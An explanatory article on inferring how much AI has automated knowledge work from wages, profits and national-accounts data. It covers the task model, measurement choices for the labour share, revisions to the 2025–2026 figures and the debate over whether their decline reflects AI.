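# Measuring how far AI has automated knowledge work, using economic and company data

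## How automation shows up in wages, profits and costs

Knowledge work is work whose product is mainly information or judgement, such as software, contracts, insurance decisions and research papers. AI systems now do some of it, but how much is hard to say because nobody keeps a register of which tasks are done by people and which by machines. Employers do report wages, companies publish accounts, and statistical offices add up what each industry produces and who gets the proceeds. Economists therefore use these records of payments to infer how much work has been automated. When a machine takes over a task, the wage that a person used to earn for it goes to the machine's owner, to the firm as profit, or to customers as a lower price.

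Inferring automation from wages, profits and costs requires a theory of how tasks, prices and payments fit together. The usual one is the task model of production, whose core is a single formula. The model implies that machines can do more and more of the work while making up a shrinking share of costs, which makes automation hard to measure directly from the accounts.

### Value added and who receives it

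Value added is the value of what a firm or an economy produces minus the cost of what it buys from others. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, calculates it as gross output (for most industries, sales revenue) minus intermediate inputs, also called purchased inputs, which are the goods and services an industry uses up in production. In the BEA's example, a kayak maker buys fibreglass, rubber, aluminium and energy. Its kayak sales minus those costs equal its value added, which covers its one employee's pay, taxes and the owner's profit. Summed over all industries, value added equals gross domestic product.

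The labour share is the part of value added that workers receive as wages and benefits. The capital share is the part that pays for machines, software, buildings and other capital. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses official data in which labour's share averaged 65 per cent and capital's 35 per cent in the American private business sector between 1950 and 2023. Capital's share varies widely between industries. It was 20 per cent in retail trade and 57 per cent in farming. We can therefore learn little about AI, or any other machine, from the level of the share at one moment, and changes within an industry are more informative.

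Labour's share of value added depends on profit as well as on wages and machine costs. If a firm pays 60 in wages and 20 for the use of its machines, and keeps 20 as profit, labour's share is 60 per cent of value added but 75 per cent of costs. Economists often assume perfect competition, as Jones and Tonetti do, which makes this profit zero and the two percentages equal. Where competition is weak, the percentages differ, and a firm that automates and keeps the saving as profit will show a larger drop in its labour share than the cost of its new machines can account for.

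### Automation, augmentation and new tasks

A job consists of many tasks, and so does making any product. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) uses the smartphone as an example. Producing one involves designing it, making the chip and the battery, assembling the parts, checking the result, keeping the stock records and getting the phone to a shop. Craft workers, unskilled workers or robots might do the assembly, and new technology changes which of them can do it most cheaply.

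Automation means a machine does a task that a person used to do, as when software takes over office tasks or a robot takes over welding. The payment for the task moves from wages to capital, and in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues this always lowers the labour share.

With augmentation, a person keeps the task but does it faster or better with a machine's help. A better drill, for example, makes a worker more productive only at drilling. Acemoglu and two colleagues find that the effect on the labour share is ambiguous. Workers may not gain either. If translators become twice as fast but customers want only slightly more translation, demand for translators' hours falls, and their pay may fall too. For this reason, the economists object to calling every technology that works alongside people "augmenting".

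Technology can also create new tasks, such as the programming and systems-integration work that came with computers. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls this the "reinstatement effect" and argues that it counteracts the displacement automation causes and always raises the labour share.

A better machine can also replace an older one, as when a firm swaps its inventory software for a more powerful package. No person loses or gains a task, but this case causes most of the difficulty in interpreting cost shares.

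Whether AI has automated or augmented work depends on how finely the work is divided into tasks. When a lawyer corrects a contract drafted by an AI system, the AI has augmented the lawyer if producing a contract counts as one task, but it has automated the drafting if drafting and correcting count as separate tasks. Jones and Tonetti use the finer division. In their model, a better computer improves performance only on the tasks it does itself, not on those a person does unaided. The worker's productivity and pay can still rise because the two sets of tasks depend on each other.

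### The task model

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, analysed inventions that reduce the need for labour but increase the need for capital, and found that only countries with high productivity adopt them. Such an invention pays only where the labour it saves is expensive enough, and the same is true of an AI system. A score for how much of a job AI could do or speed up measures exposure. Automation covers only the tasks that a machine has taken over, and whether an exposed task is automated depends on how the cost of the AI system compares with the cost of the labour it would save.

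Acemoglu and Restrepo later developed Zeira's idea into a more general framework. In a simplified version, production requires many tasks of equal weight. Machines do a fraction *b* of them at a cost of *c_K* per unit of task, and people do the rest at a cost of *c_L* per unit, which is the wage divided by the amount of work a worker completes.

The remaining ingredient is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, *s*. It describes how strongly the mix of tasks shifts when their relative price changes. If machine tasks become 1 per cent cheaper relative to human tasks, the firm uses about *s* per cent more of them relative to human tasks. The amount of each task that the firm uses is then proportional to its unit cost raised to the power −*s*. Spending is cost times amount, which makes it proportional to the unit cost raised to the power 1−*s*. Add up the spending on the machines' tasks,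 divide by the spending on all tasks, and the result is capital's share of costs:

capital's cost share = b·c_K^(1−s) / [b·c_K^(1−s) + (1−b)·c_L^(1−s)]

The outcome depends on whether *s*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below or above 1. If it is below 1, tasks are complements. A law firm whose document searches become nearly free will run more of them, but it still has to send someone to court, and extra searches can't replace that person. If *s* is above 1, tasks are substitutes. A magazine that can get machine-made illustrations for almost nothing may stop commissioning drawings. In the model, a person and a machine are interchangeable within any single task, so the cheaper one does the work.

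When *s* is 1, the exponent is zero, the cost terms drop out, and capital's share equals *b*, so anyone could read the extent of automation directly from the accounts. Aghion, Jones and Jones restate this simplest form of Zeira's model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They point out that capital's share should have climbed steadily under this model, because automation has been going on since the Industrial Revolution, but it was roughly stable for most of the twentieth century.

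### A worked example

Set the unit cost of human work at 1 and let machine costs vary.

| Tasks that machines do (b) | Machine cost per unit (c_K) | Elasticity (s) | Capital's cost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 80% | 0.01 | 0.5 | 29% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2 | 80% |

With *s* at 0.5, the exponent 1−*s* is also 0.5, so each cost enters as its square root. In the second row, the square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so machine tasks contribute 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Human tasks contribute 0.2, so capital's share is 0.4 out of 0.6, or 67 per cent. In the third row, the machine cost has fallen by a further factor of 25, to 0.01. Its square root is 0.1, so machine tasks contribute 0.08 and capital's share is 0.08 out of 0.28, or 29 per cent.

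Compared with the first row, automation has risen from half the tasks to four-fifths, but capital's share has fallen from 50 per cent to 29. The firm uses more of the machine tasks as they get cheaper, but when tasks are complements, the extra quantity does not make up for the lower price. When tasks are substitutes, it more than makes up for it, so in the last row machines do only half the tasks, at a quarter of the human cost, but account for 80 per cent of the spending.

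This is consistent with the finding that automation lowers the labour share. If machine costs stay at 0.25 and *b* rises from 50 to 80 per cent, capital's share doubles from 33 to 67 per cent. Capital's share falls again when machines get cheaper at tasks they already do. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the effect of such improvements on the labour share as minor and ambiguous in direction. The direction is ambiguous because cheaper machines also encourage firms to automate more tasks. The effect in the example is large because the assumed fall in price is very large, which would be unrealistic for most machinery but is not for computing.

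Pay can fall even as labour's share of costs rises. In the same model, a unit of output that costs $1 when people do everything costs 36 cents in the second row and about 8 cents in the third. Between those rows, labour's share of the cost rises from 33 to 71 per cent, but wages per unit of output fall from 12 cents to under 6. Workers as a group earn more only if output grows enough to outweigh that fall.

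Augmentation can look like automation in these numbers. If, in the first row, a free AI assistant makes people twice as fast and wages stay the same, human work costs 0.5 per unit. Capital's share then rises from 50 to 59 per cent, even though no task has been automated. If wages then double to match the higher productivity, the share returns to 50 per cent. With *s* at 2 and wages unchanged, the same assistant would instead reduce capital's share to 33 per cent.

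New tasks for people can lower capital's share even when all existing automation stays in place. If eighty of a hundred tasks are automated, under the conditions in the second row, adding twenty new tasks lowers that share from 67 to 50 per cent.

An analyst can observe the capital share but has to infer *b*. A capital share of 29 per cent is consistent with machines doing 80 per cent of tasks, if they cost a hundredth as much as people and *s* is 0.5. It is equally consistent with machines doing 29 per cent of tasks if they cost the same as people, or 0.4 per cent if they cost a hundredth as much and *s* is 2. Without separate evidence on relative costs and the elasticity, a cost share hardly constrains the estimate of *b*.

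### Whether tasks are complements

The available evidence suggests that *s* is below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that supports an average elasticity between capital and labour of 0.3, and two more recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms adjust the mix of tasks and also give more tasks to machines, and estimates for capital and labour as a whole include both responses. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 for tasks, which would make capital's share in the third row of the table 14 per cent instead of 29. These estimates are for capital in general, so applying them to AI assumes that it will behave like other capital.

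Computers offer a more direct precedent. Their share of value added in American private business rose from around 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, but has fallen to 3.0 per cent since 2000, even as computers spread into nearly every office task. The share fell because the price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as the model implies when *s* is below 1. A falling share could also mean that firms had given work back to people, but nobody believes that happened. Anyone tracking automation by computers' share of income would therefore have wrongly concluded that it peaked around the turn of the century.

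Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts matrices quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Economists call tasks like this decision weak links. Output depends on the scarcest task, so the money goes to that task.

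Software's share of spending shows how much a further cut in its price would save. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a summary of Jones's argument, puts software spending at about 2 per cent of the American economy. A 10 per cent fall in software prices would therefore save the economy about 0.2 per cent of its costs. The share doesn't measure how many tasks software already does, or how badly the economy would cope without it.

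Complementarity could also explain why capital's share of income has been stable. Aghion and colleagues model a case where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, starting from none. Capital's share rises at first and then levels off at around one third. People end up doing a vanishing fraction of the tasks but still earn about two-thirds of all income, because their work is essential and has become expensive relative to everything else. The result shows that a flat capital share is compatible with almost complete automation, but it depends on the pace of automation they chose, and they say economists do not know enough to pick the right one.

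Acemoglu and Restrepo explain the flat share of income differently. People may acquire new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, which would keep *b* itself constant. A flat share is therefore consistent both with machines doing nearly all work and with no change in the division of work between people and machines. Distinguishing the two requires data on the tasks themselves, which official statistics do not contain. To apply the model to American history, Jones and Tonetti had to get their estimates of automated tasks from ChatGPT.

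AI probably brings automation and cheaper machines at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects on capital's share of income. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which the data that firms accumulate makes machines better at tasks they already do and also extends automation to new ones. If tasks are complements, those changes push capital's share in opposite directions, so a period of rapid progress could leave it roughly unchanged.

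### Why knowledge work is harder to measure than factory work

Calculating the unit costs in the formula requires a countable unit of output. A car plant can count welds and compare the cost of a robot's weld with that of a person's, but legal advice and management have no such unit. An hour of a consultant's time measures input, and the number of reports or lines of code is a poor measure of output, especially when a machine can produce any number of them on request.

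The quality of AI tools and of people's work can also change without affecting what a company pays. An AI subscription may cost $20 a month both this year and next while the model behind it becomes able to do twice as much, which halves the cost per task. An analyst who finishes a report in half the time may have become more productive or may have stopped checking the figures, and the payroll looks the same either way. Statisticians face quality changes in manufactured goods too, but they can at least compare the specifications of those goods.

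How firms pay for automation affects where its cost appears in the accounts. A factory owns its robots, and their cost comes out of the capital share, but an office usually rents its AI by subscription or by the amount of use. Under the BEA's definition, a service that a firm uses up in production is a purchased input, so its cost is subtracted before the labor and capital shares are calculated.

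Suppose an insurance-claims office has $1 million in fees, $200,000 in purchased inputs and $600,000 in wages. Its value added is $800,000 and its labour share is 75 per cent. It then replaces staff who cost $200,000 with an AI system that costs $150,000 a year. If the office owns the system, value added stays at $800,000 and the labour share falls to 50 per cent. If it rents the system, value added falls to $650,000 and the labour share is 62 per cent, even though the same staff have lost the same tasks. The $150,000 difference in value added is revenue for the AI supplier, which may be in a different industry or country.

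## Calculating labour's share from national accounts

The official labour share for the United States was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the December release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). For the same quarter, International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives employee pay as 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, a commentary for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, arrive at 68.3 per cent for the second quarter.

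These figures differ because their compilers made different choices about which part of the economy to cover, what to count as pay and what to divide it by. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023) reprints the BEA's income figures for 2019, which show how much the denominator matters. Employees received $11.4 trillion in wages and benefits that year.

| Denominator (whole US economy, 2019) | Trillion dollars | Employees' pay as a share |
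|---|---|---|
| Gross domestic product (GDP) | 21.5 | 53.2% |
| Minus taxes on production, net of subsidies | 20.0 | 57.1% |
| Minus self-employed people's income as well | 18.5 | 61.9% |
| Minus depreciation as well | 15.0 | 76.3% |

The gap between two versions of labour's share matters for tracking automation only if it changes over time, because one version can then fall while the other stays flat.

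### Choosing the sector

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measure of labour's share covers nonfarm business, which produced about 76 per cent of GDP in 2025. It leaves out farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and households, including the homes that people own and live in.

Housing is the easiest of these to exclude. The national accounts treat the rent homeowners would otherwise pay as income, and almost all of it counts as capital income. No one's job depends on this imputed rent, and statisticians have to estimate it, so including it only adds noise. DiSalvo and York put it at 3.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026, when employees' pay was 50.4 per cent. Excluding imputed rent from the total would raise pay's share to 52.3 per cent.

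Including government raises labour's share, because the national accounts record government's value added as pay plus depreciation, with no profit. Karabarbounis thinks the best reason for leaving government out is that it does not choose between people and machines as a private firm does. Government and nonprofits make up roughly 15 per cent of the economy. If pay were 80 per cent of their output, removing them would lower labour's share from 50.4 per cent for the whole economy to about 45 per cent.

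Some economists calculate labour's share only for corporations, which account for 50 to 60 per cent of GDP. Corporations report wages and profits separately, so economists don't have to guess how to split self-employed people's income between labour and capital. Karabarbounis prefers this measure, along with one for the whole economy.

Labour's share calculated from national accounts can understate what knowledge workers earn, because those who own businesses can take some of their pay as profit. Since 1986, changes in American tax law have encouraged many businesses to become "pass-throughs", whose profits go onto the owners' personal tax returns. A doctor who owns her practice, for example, can take much of her pay as profit. NBER's *Rise of Pass-Throughs Understates Labor's Share of Income* (2022), a summary of research by Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, reports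 that labour's share of corporate value added fell from about 63 to about 58 per cent over 40 years. About a third of that decline may come from the growth of pass-throughs and the way their owners pay themselves. In 2017, according to Chicago Booth, owner-managers of S corporations, one type of pass-through, received $99 billion as profits that would otherwise have been wages.

Most of the missing labour income is in professional services, finance and health care. An analyst who saw labour's share of corporate income fall in those industries could easily mistake a change in accounting for an effect of AI.

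### What counts as pay

Of the 50.4 cents that employees received in the second quarter of 2026, 8.9 cents were benefits, so a chart of wages and salaries alone shows a labour share almost nine percentage points lower. That measure also falls whenever employers shift pay from wages towards health insurance or pensions.

The BEA also counts gains on non-qualified stock options, a common type, when employees exercise them. If an engineer received options in 2021 and exercises them in 2026, her gain adds to labour's share in 2026. During a stock-market boom, such gains could keep the measured labour share of technology companies from falling even as they cut staff.

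Self-employed people are the hardest case, because their income pays for both their work and their equipment. Karabarbounis gives the example of an Uber driver, who earns money both for driving and for supplying the car. Suppose the driver makes $60,000 after expenses for 2,000 hours of work. One method assumes that the driver's time is worth the same as an employee's. If employed drivers cost $25 an hour, $50,000 is labour income and $10,000 is capital income. The other method applies the labour share of companies that employ drivers. If that share is 70 per cent, $42,000 is labour income.

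The BLS uses the first method because it needs only hours and pay, which are available every quarter. However, the estimate doesn't depend on what self-employed people actually earn. If employed drivers cost $32 an hour, the method would put the Uber driver's labour income at $64,000, more than the driver's whole income. The BLS's *Estimating the US labor share* reports a similar problem at the national level, where for 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987 the method implied that self-employed people's capital had negative income.

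Since then the error has gone in the opposite direction. DiSalvo and York estimate that the BLS method assigned less than a fifth of self-employment income to capital in 1990 and assigns about half today. Self-employment income is 6.7 per cent of gross domestic income, so this shift lowers the measured labour share by about 2 percentage points, even if the self-employed work no differently. In a 2013 study cited in the BLS article, Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin attributed about a third of the decline they observed in the labour share to the same assumption.

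Karabarbounis prefers the second method, arguing that a business's technology should not change just because its legal form does. The simplest way to apply it is to remove self-employment income from the denominator, as in the third row of the table, which gives 61.9 per cent for 2019. Counting all self-employment income as capital income would give 57.1 per cent, and counting it all as labour income would give 64.9 per cent, so even these extreme assumptions differ by less than eight percentage points.

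The BLS publishes a second series, which measures labour's share of combined labour and capital costs. It blends two approaches and adjusts the estimates so that they add up to what the self-employed earned. This share was 67.7 per cent in 2000, according to the *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* table from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service. The headline series was 63.9 per cent at the start of that year, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. The second series is probably better for studying technology, but it is published annually, about 16 months after the year it covers.

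### Gross or net of depreciation

Depreciation is the value that buildings, machines and software lose as they wear out or become obsolete. It equalled nearly 17 per cent of American income in the second quarter of 2026. DiSalvo and York subtract it from income because neither workers nor investors receive it. They also subtract taxes on production and on corporate income, which brings labour's share to 68.3 per cent.

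Choosing a net or gross measure changes the trend in labour's share as well as its level. On DiSalvo and York's net measure, employees' share was about 69 per cent in the late 1940s, rose to about 75 per cent in the 1970s and has since come back down, a pattern they call a round trip. Gross measures look worse for workers partly because they include depreciation, and firms now own more software and computers, which lose value quickly.

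The net labour share is a reasonable choice for studying what people can afford to consume, but a poor one for measuring automation, because the cost of a short-lived machine is mostly depreciation. Suppose a firm has value added of 100, of which 60 is wages and 10 is depreciation. It replaces a third of its payroll with servers that cost 20 a year, all of it depreciation. The gross labour share falls from 60 to 40 per cent, while the net share falls only half as far, from 67 to 57 per cent, for the same loss of work. Karabarbounis also favours gross output for questions about production, since replacing worn-out capital uses real resources. He adds that net figures are less accurate because statisticians have to estimate depreciation.

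### Taxes and tariffs

Value added at market prices includes sales taxes, property taxes and customs duties. The BEA explains that tariff revenue goes to the federal government, not to the businesses that import or sell the goods, but still counts towards GDP. The headline BLS series includes these taxes in the denominator, so they reduce labour's measured share as if they were non-labour income.

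Take an economy with wages of 56, profits of 38 and taxes on production of 6. Total value is 100 and the unadjusted labour share is 56 per cent. Without the taxes, the denominator is 94 and the share is 59.6 per cent. Now the government imposes a tariff that lifts taxes to 8, and firms pass all of it on to customers, so that total value rises to 102:

unadjusted share = 56 / 102 = 54.9%

share without taxes = 56 / (102 − 8) = 59.6%

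The unadjusted share has dropped by more than a point even though no machine has taken over any task. Removing the taxes corrects this only because the firms passed the tariff on. If they had absorbed it, profits would be 36 and total value would still be 100. The adjusted share would then rise to 56 / 92, or 60.9 per cent, because the adjustment removes the tax but not its effect on profits.

Industry figures need particular care because the BEA books customs duties under wholesale trade, so a tariff increase lowers wholesalers' unadjusted labour share regardless of any changes in staffing. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that some of the recent tariffs were unlawful, and the government owes importers about $166 billion. These refunds do not reverse the effect on labour's share, because the BEA treats them as a one-off capital transfer that affects neither GDP nor profits from current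 production.

For tracking automation, labour's share is therefore best calculated from the gross value added of corporations or nonfarm business, excluding taxes on production. Self-employment income should be either left out or split between labour and capital in a fixed proportion. Taxes on corporate profits should stay in because they are paid out of capital income.

### Record lows and revisions

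The first official estimate of labour's share was a record low for five quarters in a row, from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, but later revisions erased some of those records. *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported 53.8 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced the same figure for the fourth. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, then reported 54.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2026 as the lowest ever. This higher figure was a record low only because statisticians had since revised the earlier ones upward.

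| Quarter | First reading | Implied by the November 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, third | 53.8% | 53.9% |
| 2025, fourth | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| 2026, first | 54.1% | 54.0% |
| 2026, second | 52.9% | 53.4% |

The right-hand column requires some calculation. The November edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives the labour share only for the third quarter of 2026, at 53.0 per cent, but it also lists indexes of unit labour costs (pay per unit of output) and output prices. The labour share is proportional to unit labour costs divided by output prices, so the second-quarter share is 53.0 × (124.6/132.0) / (124.4/132.7), or 53.4 per cent.

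The year's most quoted figure for labour's share was the one for the second quarter of 2026. GDN Online reported a first estimate of 52.9 per cent, and a month later the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* revised it to 52.8 per cent. At that point the share appeared to have fallen by 0.9 percentage points in three months, but the annual update of the national accounts at the end of September reduced the fall to about 0.6 points.

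Revisions to output and pay both change the labour share. In November, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised estimated third-quarter growth from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent a year. Estimated pay hardly changed, so the labour share for that quarter fell from 53.0 to 52.7 per cent. Pay estimates can change more. The first estimate of growth in unit labour costs for the fourth quarter of 2025 was 4.6 per cent a year. That estimate had fallen to 2.1 per cent by June 2026, as Quartz (2026) reported, and risen to 4.7 per cent by November.

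A first reading can therefore easily be wrong by half a point, which is as much as the share usually moves in a quarter. The follow-up release about a month later can also be revised. It lowered the share for the first quarter of 2026 from 54.1 to 53.7 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the annual update then reversed most of that cut. It makes sense to wait for the first annual update, which can take almost a year, and to compare averages over four quarters. Even then the figures are not final, since the 2026 update changed data as far back as 2021.

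### The dispute over the 2026 figures

In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, argues that AI agents are near-perfect substitutes for some workers and are getting cheaper fast, so he expects firms to shift spending from wages to capital. He calls a falling labour share the "surefire marker" of the adoption of AI agents. He finds that, with taxes on production removed, labour's share of private nonfarm business income fell from 69 per cent in 2000 to 61 per cent in 2022, but has not declined since ChatGPT appeared in November of that year.

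The tax correction is sound and can explain much of the gap between his series and the headline share up to early 2026, when his data end. In the November indexes, the headline share fell from about 54.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 54.0 per cent two years later. The tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down had brought in about $166 billion. If the government had collected all of it within a year, it would have equalled about 0.7 per cent of nonfarm business output and lowered the share by about 0.4 points.

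This explanation does not fit the next two quarters. Taxes would have had to rise by almost 2 per cent of output, or nearly $500 billion a year, within six months to lower the headline share from 54.0 to 53.0 per cent. Profits rose by about that much, with the BEA recording increases of $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, at annual rates.

Taxes do not explain the longer decline either. Taxes on production, net of subsidies, were 6.9 per cent of GDP in 2019 and 7.0 per cent of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026. Between those dates, employees' share of the whole economy fell by just under 3 percentage points, with or without the correction. Much of that fall came before ChatGPT was released. DiSalvo and York find that the largest jump in capital's share since 2000 happened in 2020 and 2021.

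The recent fall in labour's share is real, but it is not in itself a sign of automation. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, by the former White House economist Jared Bernstein, gives an identity in which the percentage change in the labour share equals growth in hourly pay, minus inflation in the prices of what firms sell, minus productivity growth. In the November data for the year to the third quarter of 2026, pay grew by 4.5 per cent, output prices by 4.1 per cent and productivity by 2.1 per cent, which implies a fall of 1.7 per cent in the labour share. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* series shows a fall of 1.6 per cent, and the difference is due to rounding.

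Productivity growth of 2.1 per cent is about the average since 1947. Prices rose unusually fast, at an annual rate of 7.0 per cent in the second quarter, during a spell of oil-driven inflation, and firms raised them faster than pay. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (2026), in *'I don't think there's a floor'*, that the productivity gains behind the wider gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom.

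The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, disputes that workers have lost much. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, argues this by comparing how fast different kinds of American income grew between the first quarters of 2015 and 2026.

| Type of income | Growth, 2015–2026 |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 68% |
| Rental income, including imputed rent | 92% |
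| Taxes on production and imports | 87% |
| Corporate profits after tax | 113% |
| Dividends and interest paid out | 52% |
| Profits that companies kept | 168% |

Long points out that homeowners, many of whom are workers, receive the imputed rent, and that the taxes go to the government. Shareholders' dividends and interest grew more slowly than wages. Companies kept most of the growth in profits, which they can use for investment and research.

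Her argument about taxes is the same as Prakken's, and it is correct but limited. Her argument about rent cannot explain the record low in the BLS series, because that series excludes owner-occupied homes. The main disagreement is about retained profits, and Karabarbounis had already answered that point. Profits that a company reinvests still belong to its shareholders, who expect a return on them later. In his example, an economy produces 100, pays 60 in wages and earns 40 in profit, of which it pays out 20 and invests 20. The labour share is 60 per cent. Leaving out the invested profit raises it to 75 per cent. If companies then paid out 30 and invested 10, that measure would drop to 67 per cent without any change in what workers did or earned.

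Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, looked at the return on capital, which should be normal if the fall in labour's share were only an accounting artefact. According to Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, he found that the return at nonfinancial corporations was well above historical norms through the first quarter of 2026, and higher after the pandemic than before it. This supports Bernstein's view that the decline is real even after allowing for measurement bias, though the timing again suggests a cause that predates current AI systems.

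Long makes a stronger case when she says that the labour share is a poor measure of how well workers are doing. According to the November figures, hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent more than consumer prices in the year to the third quarter, while labour's share of output fell. But for measuring automation, it doesn't matter whether the income that shifted away from labour went into dividends or a new data centre.

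Labour's share is also a less reliable marker of automation than Prakken suggests. When tasks are complements, cheaper machines can offset automation's effect on the share, so a flat share since 2022 is weak evidence that AI has automated little.

### Other countries

Measurement choices matter at least as much outside the United States. Karabarbounis finds that the labour share has fallen in most countries of Europe and Asia, and by roughly 6 points worldwide since 1980. Gilbert Cette, Lorraine Koehl and Thomas Philippon found no general decline in a group of advanced economies. They corrected for three sources of bias: the choice of start and end dates, the treatment of self-employment and the inclusion of housing income, according to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The labor share is not in general falling* (2019). After those corrections, they considered the fall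 in the American share since 2000 a puzzle.

The two results are less contradictory than they seem because the world total includes emerging economies. Start dates matter because a series that begins at an unusually high point will show a decline even if the share only returns to normal. Self-employment is harder to correct for abroad because the international accounting standard has no separate entry for the income of the self-employed, so researchers have to use the surplus of unincorporated businesses instead. Karabarbounis recommends the corporate labour share for comparing countries because it avoids most of this problem and keeps the mix of activities fairly similar across them.

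## Separating automation from other causes of a falling labour share

Labour's share can fall because of automation, but also because of higher profit margins, foreign competition, weaker unions or a change in the mix of industries. Economists can rule out a change in the industry mix with simple arithmetic. They need evidence on profits, prices and trade to separate the other causes, and a model to estimate how much automation took place. The main models give different estimates for the same decades.

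### Changes within industries and shifts between them

Labour's share for the whole economy is the average of each industry's labour share, weighted by the industry's part of total value added. It falls if industries pay workers less of what they produce, or if industries with low labour shares grow faster than the rest. A standard formula separates the two:

change in labour's share = Σ (average weight × change in industry's labour share) + Σ (average labour share of industry × change in its weight)

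Both sums run over all industries, and each average is the mean of the first-year and last-year values. The first sum is the within-industry part and the second is the between-industry part.

Suppose an economy consists of law firms and software companies, each producing half of value added. Labour's share is 80 per cent in law and 40 per cent in software, so it is 60 per cent overall. Ten years later, labour's share has fallen to 76 per cent in law and 38 per cent in software, and software has grown to 60 per cent of value added. The overall share is now 53.2 per cent, a fall of 6.8 percentage points.

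within = 0.45 × (−4) + 0.55 × (−2) = −2.9

between = 78 × (−0.10) + 39 × (+0.10) = −3.9

More than half of the fall comes from the growth of software, which would have lowered the average even if neither industry had changed how it worked.

*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, applies this split to fourteen sectors of the American economy. It uses the payroll share, which leaves out benefits, and compares 1999–2004, 2007–2012 and 2019–2024. In all three periods the entire decline came from within industries, and shifts between industries contributed little or nothing. The pandemic moved a lot of activity between sectors, but most of that movement soon reversed.

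The changing mix of industries therefore doesn't explain the labour share's fall after the pandemic, at least when the economy is divided into only fourteen sectors. If one information sector includes both newspapers and search engines, for example, a shift from newspapers to search engines counts as a change within a sector. The data also stop in 2024, before the sharp drop of 2026.

The same researchers found that labour's share after the pandemic followed the pattern of recessions before 2000, rising sharply, then declining in the recovery and flattening out. Because a recovery lowers labour's share even without automation, a test for automation should compare years at similar points in the business cycle.

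Automation can also show up in the between-industry part, particularly when firms rent their AI. For example, the insurance-claims office replaced $200,000 of wages with a $150,000 AI subscription, which reduced its value added from $800,000 to $650,000. If the AI supplier buys no inputs from other firms and pays $30,000 of the $150,000 to its own staff, labour's share of the two businesses' combined value added falls from 75 to 54 per cent. The formula attributes 12 points of that fall to changes within industries and 9 to shifts between them, although automation caused all of it. A large between-industry part would once have been evidence against automation, but that evidence is now weaker if the growing industry sells AI to the shrinking ones.

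### Rival causes and the evidence they leave

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) lists technology, globalisation, changes in market structure, declining union power and demographics as the leading explanations of the fall in labour's share. Most of these causes would leave some evidence besides the fall itself.

| Cause | What happens | What else an analyst should find |
|---|---|---|
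| Market power | Firms raise prices further above costs | Profits rise, but labour's share of costs holds steady |
| Dominant firms | Sales move to firms with low labour shares | The typical firm's labour share hardly changes |
| Globalisation | Labour-intensive work moves abroad | Imports rise, and the fall is largest in industries that trade |
| Weaker bargaining | Workers accept less for the same work | Pay lags behind output per hour without extra spending on machines |
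| Cheaper capital goods | Firms buy more equipment per worker | Equipment prices fall relative to wages |
| Automation | Machines take over tasks | Payroll falls for particular tasks while output holds up |

Market power can lower labour's share of value added without any automation. If the earlier firm, with 60 in wages, 20 in machine costs and 20 in profit, can raise prices until its profit is 40, labour's share of value added drops from 60 to 50 per cent, while its share of costs stays at 75 per cent. Machines' share of value added also falls, from 20 to 17 per cent, whereas automation would have raised it. The two causes are hard to distinguish in practice because company accounts do not separate profit from the normal return that investors require on machines. An economist has to assume a required rate of return, and a small change in that rate can reclassify profit as capital cost.

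The growth of dominant firms can lower an industry's labour share, but only data on individual firms can reveal this effect. Suppose two insurers each produce half of their industry's value added, one with a labour share of 70 per cent and the other with 40 per cent. The industry's labour share is 55 per cent. If the second insurer grows to produce 70 per cent of the industry's value added, the industry's labour share falls to 49 per cent, even though neither company's own labour share has changed.

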